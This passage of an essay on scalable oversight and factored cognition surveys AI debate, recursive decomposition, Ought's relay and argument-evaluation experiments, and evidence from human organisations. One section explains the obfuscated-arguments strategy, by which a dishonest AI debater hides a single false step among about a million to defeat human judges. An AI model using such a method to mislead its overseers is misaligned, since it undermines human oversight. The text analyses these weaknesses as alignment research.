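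The theorem requires every text to have room for the original problem as well as the working, so it does not help the archive's nodes, which can read only ten of the 1,000 documents. The depth needed may also be exponential. Even modest depth can cause trouble in practice. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that deeper recursion in a related system led to redundant calls and long delays.

Yang and colleagues tested their approach on logic puzzles in which the solver must decide whether a set of conditions can all be true together. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on records of a standard search, which guesses one fact, calls itself on the simplified puzzle, and tries the opposite guess if that fails. On 100 new puzzles at each level, the model got 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones right. It had not trained on hard puzzles, and guessing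 would get 50% of them right. The best results from much larger models were 88%, 65% and 53%, but those models had no training on the search records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. The researchers included the original puzzle in every call, which gave each call more context than the basic theory requires.

A second experiment, on Go with a 4 × 4 board, was a fairer comparison. Three small models of the same size learned from the same searches. One wrote everything in a single text, one could erase finished work and keep summaries, and one used calls:

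| Measure | Single text | With erasing | With calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the whole search | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Same, for longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Most tokens visible at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three identified the right winner at least 96% of the time on searches of familiar length, so a right answer was weak evidence of a sound search. Because an exact solver generated the training searches, the experiment shows that a model can learn to follow a good decomposition, which is easier than inventing one.

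Yang and colleagues reply to the concern about accumulating errors that one mistake could also spoil a single text of the same length. They add that deleting the working after each call keeps its mistakes away from other parts of the task. That does contain mistakes in the working, but a wrong answer still goes back to the parent. Recursion also has its greatest theoretical advantage on extremely long computations, where small error rates matter most.

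### Flaws that nobody can find

The results for debate assume that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that this assumption often failed in experiments. People debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

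They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding such factors can be far beyond any practical computer. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and supports this with the subclaims that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

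A more general method works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. One of these two steps must be false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater then defends each step in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. After 20 rounds there are about a million steps.

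Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. One honest physics argument had around 30 nodes in less than half of its tree, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are in P, judges can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is roughly the class of problems with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and a judge to check, and it is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

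HCH would avoid this problem because an unlimited tree could check all million steps. IDA might still have it, since it trains a model to answer subquestions without expanding them. Barnes explained in a comment that a decomposition may include questions the model can't answer, and that it may be impossible to tell a bad decomposition from a good one without expanding the entire tree.

### Betting on where the flaw is

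*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format in which a critic can win without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim further, Bob estimates the new pieces, and her bet pays off if his new estimates imply that the original one should move in the direction she predicted. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

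Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so her main claim fails. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero, so her obfuscated argument gives her no expected gain from these bets.

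But Bob could use the same estimates against an honest argument whose ten subclaims are all true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, so Alice would gain little by exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. If any two of three true pieces of evidence would be enough to support the conclusion, ρ is only 1.5, because two of the answers must be wrong at once to overturn the conclusion.

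With these definitions, they proved two things:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument with d levels of splitting, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin, and it needs only moderately more computation than hers.

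Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If each claim splits into three subclaims and there are ten levels, picking branches at random would find a single flaw about once in 59,049 debates. With a ρ of 1.5, training needs on the order of 58 debates to get a useful signal. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for narrow splits.

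The format rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong. This makes it safer than ordinary debate but less useful, and it leaves open how to recognise an honest argument in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that conclusions drawn from many noisy pieces of evidence are often stable, and that mathematical proofs, which are not, could be checked by software instead. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether a better format could work without them. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors corrected this.

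It is also unclear whether training would find Bob's strategy. The proof shows only that a good strategy exists, because the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, and getting those would take exponential computation. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one can still be wrong.

All of these results depend on the human judgements at the bottom of the tree. Theorists usually model these judgements as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) does. Irving points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that systematic human error is a weak point of debate. If people consistently misjudge some kind of basic question, even the complete tree may give the wrong answer, and a format that perfectly reproduces that answer would be wrong too.

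### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

Some people reach correct answers without being able to explain how. The standard example is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which seemed to come to him in flashes. The 2019 post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* is about whether HCH could know everything that an AI that reasons this way would know.

The post retells a story about Ramanujan and a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. The task is to find n and the number of that house. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the whole class of problems. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my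 mind".

A tree could easily solve the puzzle as stated. If the house is number x on a street of n houses, the condition reduces to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 nodes could each test one value of n. One would find that house 204 on a street of 288 works, but nothing in the nodes' tasks would lead them to continued fractions.

In principle, an unlimited tree could find any result that has a written proof by giving each possible proof to a different node. The method is useless in practice because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols. Ramanujan's advantage was knowing which few possibilities to consider. The complexity results establish that small steps are enough for a huge range of problems, but their main weakness as evidence about real trees is that the number of steps may be impractically large.

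According to the 2019 post, step-by-step reasoning can verify his results, since other mathematicians have proved most of them, but it probably could not reproduce the intuitions behind them. A reader replied that HCH would probably have to work out how the AI reasons and then imitate it. This might take far more computation than the reasoning itself, perhaps more than any polynomial multiple.

*Intuition*, a post in a series on factored cognition, argues that Ramanujan differs from other people only in degree. Everyone relies on mental steps they can't inspect, such as judging where a ball will land. Experts have more powerful steps of this kind, usually built up over years of practice. A node that works for 15 minutes has no time to develop such steps. An expert node starts with a good set of them, but the tree can't add much to it.

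Other people could eventually prove Ramanujan's results, which makes them an easy case in one respect. Many expert judgements have no such proof. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may rightly feel that one approach will become messy, but be unable to justify this to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more questions than they could support with a written argument a layperson could check. They believe many important decisions are like this, and that supervising AI systems on them may require ways to trust what a model has learned from data without reconstructing its reasoning.

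## Experiments in which people worked on fragments of a task

A person who works on a problem for ten minutes has no time to develop an expert's intuitions, but might still make progress if the people who worked on it before left good notes. In the autumn of 2018, Ben Goldhaber led an experiment with programmers to test this, with input from Owain Evans and others at Ought.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

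The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. (For 5 there are six, such as 4 + 1 and 2 + 2 + 1.) The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this before, then took over for ten minutes, and the relay continued until somebody computed the right answer, which the website confirms automatically. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they expected the relay to be much slower.

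The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, of which 25 had chains of more than five people. They solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. Twelve hours per solved problem is far more than 90 minutes, but most of that time went into problems that nobody finished. The average problem got 72 minutes, or about seven turns if every turn lasted the full ten minutes. That might not have been enough for one person on the harder problems. The organisers warned that they had not rigorously compared the relay with solo work, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient on such problems.

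On one problem, the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. In the longest relay, 41 players worked on a problem about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program tracked which digits it had used, but one line failed to mark a number's first digit as used. The bug was still there at the end, after nearly seven hours of work, and probably explains much of the failure. Players had to understand both the problem and the code to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that.

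Catching up took a lot of time. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. If catching up takes eight minutes and the problem needs 40 minutes of work, a relay with ten-minute turns needs 20 players and 200 minutes, while one with 30-minute turns needs two players and an hour. If catching up takes ten minutes, ten-minute turns leave no time for work and the relay never finishes.

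The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a definite task. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. The interface is so simple (a number goes in, and a yes or no comes out) that a programmer can write the test in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Some players tried to make handovers easier by labelling their notes or crossing out dead ends. Others spent turns tidying the document and writing down next steps.

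John Wentworth, whose wider case against decomposition rests largely on how companies work, gives a harsher account that he heard from a participant. The notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work, until one person, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth remembered the turns as lasting about five minutes, and he called his post an intentionally one-sided rant. His account doesn't fit the problem on which players quickly built on each other's work, but it may be accurate for others. If it is, some of the four successes are not evidence for decomposition.

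Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about decomposition, had predicted something similar before anyone played. He thought that on a 45-minute problem the fifth person might ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. He expected one harder problem to take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone. He would have been much more optimistic if each turn had lasted half an hour.

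Every player in the relay could see the whole problem and all the notes, but had too little time to read them. In a tree of self-contained subtasks, each worker has less to read, because someone else has already decided what that worker needs to know. The relay is therefore better evidence about how much is lost in handovers than about whether people can write good subquestions.

### What survives a chain of retellings

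Relay players could consult the notes, but psychologists have also studied chains in which each person reads a text, puts it away and writes it down from memory for the next person. Frederic Bartlett published the classic results in 1932. In one of his experiments with drawings, an owl turned into a cat as it was copied. Texts changed a great deal even when the subject was familiar. After men who were keenly interested in sport passed on a report of a cricket match, Bartlett found that "almost every possible error has been made". Arguments tended to shrink to "a bald expression of conventional opinion", which is a concern for any decomposition tree that passes arguments up through several levels.

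Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018) measured the losses in a much larger experiment, *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*. They wrote three stories of 13 to 16 sentences, each with seven possible endings that ranged from dull to very surprising. In one, a student doesn't know the answers in a difficult exam, and the ending describes how the student gets out of trouble. Each version went through chains of three people, who had to retell it in their own words, and other participants rated how surprising the retellings were.

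After three retellings, the stories had lost 77% of their length and kept 23.5% of their details, or about five out of 20 to 24. Most of the shortening happened in the first retelling. About half of the final versions kept all of the key event at the end, another 19% kept part of it, and 31% left it out. Yet stories that were surprising in the original were still surprising after three retellings. The correlation between the surprise ratings of the original and final versions ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the story. Even when the key event was missing, the correlation was still positive, at between 0.15 and 0.46.

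The last person in such a chain may therefore know roughly how startling the original news was without knowing what it was. In a tree, a report of something alarming could similarly lose its supporting evidence on the way to the top. The person at the top would then have to go back to the source to find out whether the alarm was justified.

Retelling does more damage when each retelling comes from a new person. *Bartlett revisited* compared people who recalled a list of words several times with chains of people who passed the list on. The lists contained related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", which often lead people to recall an associated word that was never on the list, such as "sleep". Individuals recalled about as many of the original words each time, while the chains lost more of them at every link. People falsely recalled the associated words at a steady rate in both cases,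 so these words made up a growing share of what the chains passed on.

Asking for accuracy helps a little. In another experiment, psychologists sent a strange ghost story and a well-known urban legend down 16 chains of five people. They told half the chains to imagine giving a statement to a police officer, and the other half to imagine telling a friend. The police-statement chains kept about 25% of the details on average and the others about 20%, but this advantage had disappeared by the fourth person.

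In all these experiments, people had to rely on memory, so retelling chains show what may happen in a tree that passes only summaries. They are much weaker evidence about trees whose nodes have a pointer to the original text, because those nodes can check a detail before passing it on.

### Who may talk to whom

In a chain, each person hears from only one other. Researchers at MIT studied what happens when the pattern of contacts changes. In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, Leavitt (1949) seated 100 students in groups of five around a partitioned table. Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The students had to identify the shared symbol by passing written notes through slots, and a trial ended when all five had given an answer.

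Leavitt closed some of the slots to create four networks. In the circle, each student could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing. In the Y, one student had three contacts, one of whom was the fifth student's only contact. In the wheel, four students could write only to the one at the centre. Five groups used each network for 15 trials.

Any of these networks can solve the problem with eight messages: four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. The circle could in theory be the fastest. If neighbours swap notes simultaneously, it needs only three rounds of messages (14 in all), while other networks need up to five. The actual results were quite different:

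| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial, in seconds | 50 | 53 | 35 | 32 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job, out of 100 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |

The wheel groups usually settled within four or five trials on sending everything to the centre. The circle groups never found a consistent procedure, and their members mostly kept sending messages until they had an answer. Times varied so much that Leavitt didn't think the experiment had really tested the networks for speed, although the difference between the fastest trials of the circle and the wheel was statistically significant.

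A central position also made one person's misunderstanding more damaging. In one wheel group, the student at the centre mistook incoming information for answers and passed it on to everyone. The group was stuck for several trials, and largely because of this group, the wheel averaged as many errors as the chain over all 15 trials. Students in the circle made the most errors but corrected 61% of them, compared with 37% in the chain, perhaps because students in the circle could compare messages from two directions.

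Many students discovered a shortcut: each card lacked exactly one of the six symbols, so they only needed to write down the missing one. In at least one wheel group, a member who suggested this was ordered not to do it. Such a compact summary makes the task well suited to a hierarchy, so we can infer little from the wheel's success about tasks with no such summary, such as the search for contradictions in the archive.

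Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon used the same kind of laboratory task in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955). They distinguished a network's effect on how a group organises itself from its effect on how well the group does its job. This distinction helps explain Leavitt's circle, which allowed the fastest possible procedure but whose members never agreed on any procedure. It is also a reason to design the procedure for a tree of workers in advance.

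### What practice might change

Leavitt's sessions lasted about 50 minutes, and most relay players worked on only a few problems. Such short trials can reveal where work gets stuck, as when a few ten-minute turns showed that catching up could take a whole turn, but they can't establish what a practised team could do. The relay players solved only four of 40 problems, but they were new to the format, and the organisers thought players might get better at dividing problems and coordinating their work.

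More time doesn't always lead to better organisation. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Groups in which everyone could write to everyone mostly developed a system of sending information to all, and groups with one central member organised themselves around that member. Groups in which each member could write to several others, but not all, still seemed completely disorganised.

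Ought had a similar experience in 2019. It ran its tests of factored evaluation as a game, hoping that participants trying to win would discover good ways to question the experts. Participants found some interesting tactics, but many worked only under the game's rules or only for music reviews. Ought decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on the problem, and it gave the job to its own staff.

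### Why Ought switched to checking answers

These games were part of Ought's gradual move from producing answers to evaluating them. Staff had considered keeping the original trees manageable by letting an expert answer whole branches, so that participants would expand only the most difficult ones. An adversary could choose those branches by looking for places where decomposition might fail. Ought noticed that this design was already close to factored evaluation, since experts supplied answers and other people tested them.

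Another reason concerned training. A model can imitate a record of people producing an answer, but the record doesn't show how bad an imperfect imitation is. A judge who picks the better of two answers provides that information directly, and developers can use those choices as a reward.

The trees still grew large after the switch to evaluation. With six questions per judge, a full four-level tree would need 259 judges. One real tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Ought then had the honest and dishonest experts agree on a single path to explore and concede the rest of the tree to each other, much as debate replaces a whole game tree with one line of play.

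Skilled participants still misread questions and texts, so Ought also planned to give each subtask to several people and let them vote. In October 2019, Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on short reviews. It decided to test single layers of a tree before trying larger trees.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought next tested the stricter form of factored evaluation from 2020, in which each judge sees one step of a fixed argument about one of Roger Ebert's film reviews. The experts' claims about the reviews were either very likely true or very likely false, and a second expert added quotations from the review as rebuttals. Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements from people who had not read the reviews.

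Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, they saw the full argument, with subclaims between the main claim and the quotations. At least four people estimated how likely each step was to be valid. Under the weakest-link rule, one failed step was enough to reject the claim.

In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted. The first two rows cover 51 arguments and the last covers 49.

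| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

At depth 2, the procedure accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given 51% accuracy. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is too small to show that the extra level helped, particularly since some judges at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1.

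These figures also depend on two settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. The first is the percentile used to combine the judges' estimates for a step. If four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The second is the threshold that this combined figure must exceed for the step to pass. Ought chose both settings separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The depth-0 result shows how much this can inflate the figures. Judges at that depth saw no evidence and were guessing. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims, yet the fitted procedure has 55% accuracy and perfect precision.

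The depth-2 figures use the first percentile of the judges' estimates and a threshold of 23%, so one very sceptical judge was usually enough to reject a step. This worked because most judges were too trusting, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 59%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, recall was only 25% and accuracy was back to 55%.

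In one case, the expert supported the false claim that a film featured "a group of high-school activists" with the quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A careful judge who saw only these lines could reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of whom was a college graduate. In the general pattern Ought describes, a quotation by itself makes a claim more than 60% likely, while the full review makes it less than 10% likely. The evidence against the claim about the activists was scattered through the review, and no 200-character quotation captured it.

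The rules of the experiment were partly responsible, because rebuttals had to be quotations. A critic allowed to write a sentence about the characters' ages might have corrected the mistake. Ought proposed letting critics make their own claims, supported by quotations and open to rebuttal. The judge would then have a short summary of the scattered evidence, and other judges could check whether it was fair.

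Judges also overlooked gaps in arguments. One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Its subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the critic couldn't point this out with a quotation. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under the 25th-percentile setting and found that judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing in eight of them.

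True claims often failed because the evidence for them was indirect. One reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a paragraph of sympathetic description, in which no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better. But under the weakest-link rule, longer arguments are more likely to fail. The depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If the steps pass or fail independently, a recall of 42% means that each step of a true claim's argument passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time, so larger trees would also need more reliable judgements or a less strict rule.

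The experiment had other weaknesses. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited two-level arguments, and some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. Ought planned to improve the method and eventually apply it to whole collections of books. Commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020), Wei Dai later wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that no newer ones had appeared.

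## Evidence from firms and bureaucracies, and whether it applies to AI

Most participants in Ought's experiments were new to dividing up cognitive work. Firms have done it for generations, and those that do it badly enough go out of business. Economists have tested several of the models of hierarchy using records from mutual funds, factories and law offices, and the results support the models fairly well. But none of these studies measured how many tasks can be split, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much can be learned about trees of copies from the failures of human organisations.

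### Who has to approve a purchase

Sah and Stiglitz's theory of screening predicts that a group that requires unanimous approval will miss more good projects and accept fewer bad ones than a group in which any member can approve a project alone. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested this on 153,457 decisions to buy shares that 609 US mutual funds made between late 2004 and early 2007.

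Csaszar used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to work out how each fund made decisions. He then compared each fund's purchases with 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from shares the fund had held at some point over seven quarters. The comparison gives two scores, one for missing shares that did well and one for buying shares that did badly. Zero is the average for random choice, and higher scores mean worse mistakes.

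| Who decides | Funds | Shares bought per quarter | Missed winners | Bought losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Several, who must all agree | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Several, each buying independently | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

As the theory predicts, funds with independent managers bought more shares, missed fewer winners and bought more losers than funds that needed agreement. These differences remained after Csaszar controlled for each fund's size, risk and type of investment. But funds with one manager did not differ reliably from funds that needed agreement, and for every structure the two scores add up to roughly zero. The approval rule was associated with the kind of mistakes a fund made but not with how well it chose overall. Mutual funds are a poor place to look for an overall improvement because share prices are so hard to predict.

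The funds chose their own structures and almost never changed them, so Csaszar couldn't compare the same fund before and after a change. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, he assumed they all had to agree, which may be wrong for some funds. The best evidence that structure itself matters comes from comparing purchases with sales. Fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over purchases but sell semi-automatically, for instance when a price falls to a preset level. Approval rules should then affect purchases but not sales, which is what he found. A hidden difference in skill or style would probably have affected both.

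Some hierarchies require far more approvals than these funds. Csaszar cites a report that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If each reviewer independently approved 98% of good proposals, about 45% would survive 40 reviews.

*Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry* suggests that an organisation's structure also affects which kinds of information it can use. It reports that decentralised funds favour companies where the important information is soft, meaning difficult to express in numbers, and that they do better than centralised funds when investing in these companies. Centralised funds do better with companies where the information is hard. This fits the idea that numbers are easier to pass up a hierarchy than impressions. The causation could also run the other way, if funds that rely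 on personal judgement choose to decentralise.

### What firms add when they grow

In Garicano's model of experts, ordinary workers need less knowledge if their firm has more managers. Later work extended this to predict how knowledge and pay change as a firm grows. If the firm adds a layer of management, the new managers can handle the rarest problems, so people in the existing layers need less knowledge and should earn less on average. If it grows without adding a layer, people in the existing layers need more knowledge and should earn more.

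Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, checked this with records covering about 90% of value added in French manufacturing from 2002 to 2007. They sorted employees by occupation into up to four layers: production and clerical workers, supervisors, senior staff, and directors. On average, an hour of work cost a firm about €20 in the bottom layer, €27 for supervisors, €48 for senior staff and €81 for directors.

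Average wages in the existing layers fell by 12.2% relative to the general trend when firms added a layer, and those in the remaining layers rose by 12.2% when firms dropped one. In firms that kept the same number of layers, 10% growth in value added was associated with wage rises of 0.8% to 2.2%, depending on the layer and the size of the hierarchy. Firms that added layers did not cut individuals' pay. They mostly changed who worked in each layer, and tended to hire less experienced people.

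Caliendo and colleagues say they did not design the study to estimate the causal effect of reorganisation. Rising demand might lead a firm both to add managers and to hire cheaper workers, and wages are only a rough measure of knowledge. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the simple idea that growing firms pay everyone more, and the theory predicted the opposite movements in advance.

If the theory is right, growing firms gain by adding people who know more than the existing workers. A tree of copies of one model can't gain this way, although its designers could put a stronger model at the top.

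Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated the size of this gain in US law offices, where partners delegate work to associates. Their model implies that hierarchy raises output by at least 30%. It also raises the earnings of a lawyer at the 95th percentile from 3.7 to 4.8 times those of the median lawyer. They call the effect "substantial but not dramatic", explaining that lawyers' problems are diverse and their solutions tend to be customised. The 30% figure depends on the model's account of what those lawyers would have produced without a hierarchy, because there was no experiment that removed it from some offices.

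The same theory predicts that workers decide more for themselves when learning becomes easier, and less when asking for help becomes easier. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found both patterns in firms from the United States and seven European countries (*The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*). Planning and design software was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control, and data networks were associated with less autonomy.

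This study offers the strongest causal evidence, at least for communication. Regulations that individual firms didn't choose make telecommunications cost more in some countries than in others. The results held when Bloom and colleagues used these cost differences to separate the effect of networks from other differences between firms. The method assumes that the regulations affect autonomy only through the cost of communication. If the same pattern holds in AI trees, better search tools would let nodes settle more questions themselves, while easier messaging would make them rely more on a strong node above.

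### Why good interfaces may be scarce

Large firms survive partly by choosing work they can divide, so their success is weak evidence about other tasks. The size of successful companies is also hard to interpret. In a discussion of Wentworth's views, one reader pointed out that start-ups sold for over $100 million nearly always have more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also argued that a group of 100 can always match one person by letting that person do the work. Factored cognition requires the group to succeed when nobody does a large part of the task.

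Wentworth accepts that many problems divide well. Production lines divide manufacturing well, and competitive markets in interchangeable products divide work between firms. But he thinks people are bad at finding ways to divide problems that nobody has split before, which makes good interfaces scarce. If finding them were easy, he argues, somebody could make a lot of money doing it.

AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, may contain many subproblems. Wentworth says that a method that relies on splitting all of them will fail if there is even one that people can't split without missing something crucial. If a plan had 30 essential subproblems and each independently had a 95% chance of dividing well, the chance that all 30 would divide well is about 21%. A tree could do better if it could find another plan that avoids the difficult subproblem.

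The market is good evidence that cheap ways of dividing work are scarce, but weaker evidence about expensive ones, because companies look for divisions that are profitable after paying their staff. For example, searching the archive for contradictions takes 19 times as much reading if every pair of documents has to share a node. Few companies would pay for that, but an unlimited tree could do that much reading.

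Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from his work on engineering teams. He says ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. He thinks the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as long on it, because nobody would understand the device well enough to notice a badly defined task.

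Byrnes describes his last job, where he worked on algorithms, read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what users needed. He wasn't the best at any of these tasks. But sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared once someone realised users needed something slightly different. A laser specialist who knew only the laser's specification might work hard on the wrong solution.

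He compares a node to someone who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves. People who stay can speak up, without being asked, when a colleague proposes something they tried last week. In a basic tree, a node that has returned its answer can't do this. Designers could keep nodes available and send them later proposals to check, but each node would then have more to read. If 100 nodes each made one proposal and every other node checked it, that would take 9,900 checks.

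Byrnes's account is one person's experience, and engineering may be unusually interconnected, but the account does identify a specific problem with dividing up design work. Knowledge is useful in design partly because nobody can predict which other part of the project it will affect. Crémer's rule for dividing a firm into predictable parts doesn't help much if people discover the important connections only after they start work.

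### Whether copies would fail like employees

Wentworth also argues that bureaucracies fail even when their staff mean well. In his experience, most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. He saw plenty of coordination problems at several start-ups where he worked, each with about 20 people who broadly shared the same aims. Government intelligence agencies resemble HCH, the idealised tree of copies, because they gather information for a decision-maker at the top, but he sees no sign that they work better than other bureaucracies.

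Part of his explanation is that instructions never cover everything. Legislators can't write a law that settles every unusual case, so judges have to use discretion. Managers can't write complete instructions either, and they don't have time to decide each ambiguous case themselves. A tree of copies would also have ambiguous instructions, although copies might interpret them more consistently.

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, objected that this argument relies too much on human institutions. He said that nearly all economic theories of why firms exist and why markets fail assume that people have different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. Employees also have a reason to exaggerate their own contributions, so managers struggle to work out who deserves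 credit. Copies that cared only about the shared task would have no reason to do this. Dai asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour would not be enough to solve the problems of human organisations.

Part of his argument has good support. Garicano and Prat review models in which each division's manager cares more about that division than about the firm. Such managers can't be trusted to report their needs accurately, which makes coordination worse. Copies with shared aims would avoid this problem.

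Wentworth replied that assigning credit is difficult even when everyone is honest, because people have to find out whose work caused a success or failure. Similarly, he said, people learn from prices how much others value something, in addition to being given incentives. Another participant supported this with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced most of the rules with a charge of $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted each other to report their activities honestly, and they spent far less time negotiating after the change.

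The example suggests that people with shared aims can still find it hard to coordinate, since housemates who trusted each other had trouble comparing costs. It also suggests that a simple procedure can remove much of the difficulty. Dai accepted that prices help people with common aims, but said that finding out other people's costs mostly takes labour, which an unlimited tree has in abundance.

Rohin Shah gave three reasons to expect AI trees to do better than bureaucracies:

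- Typical employees don't fully share their organisation's aims. An AI worker could be trained to do its task without the other things that people want, and identical workers should have less office politics.
- Designers can develop an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. If learning a procedure takes 100 hours, a firm with 1,000 employees has to spend 100,000 hours on training, while the cost for copies stays at 100 hours.
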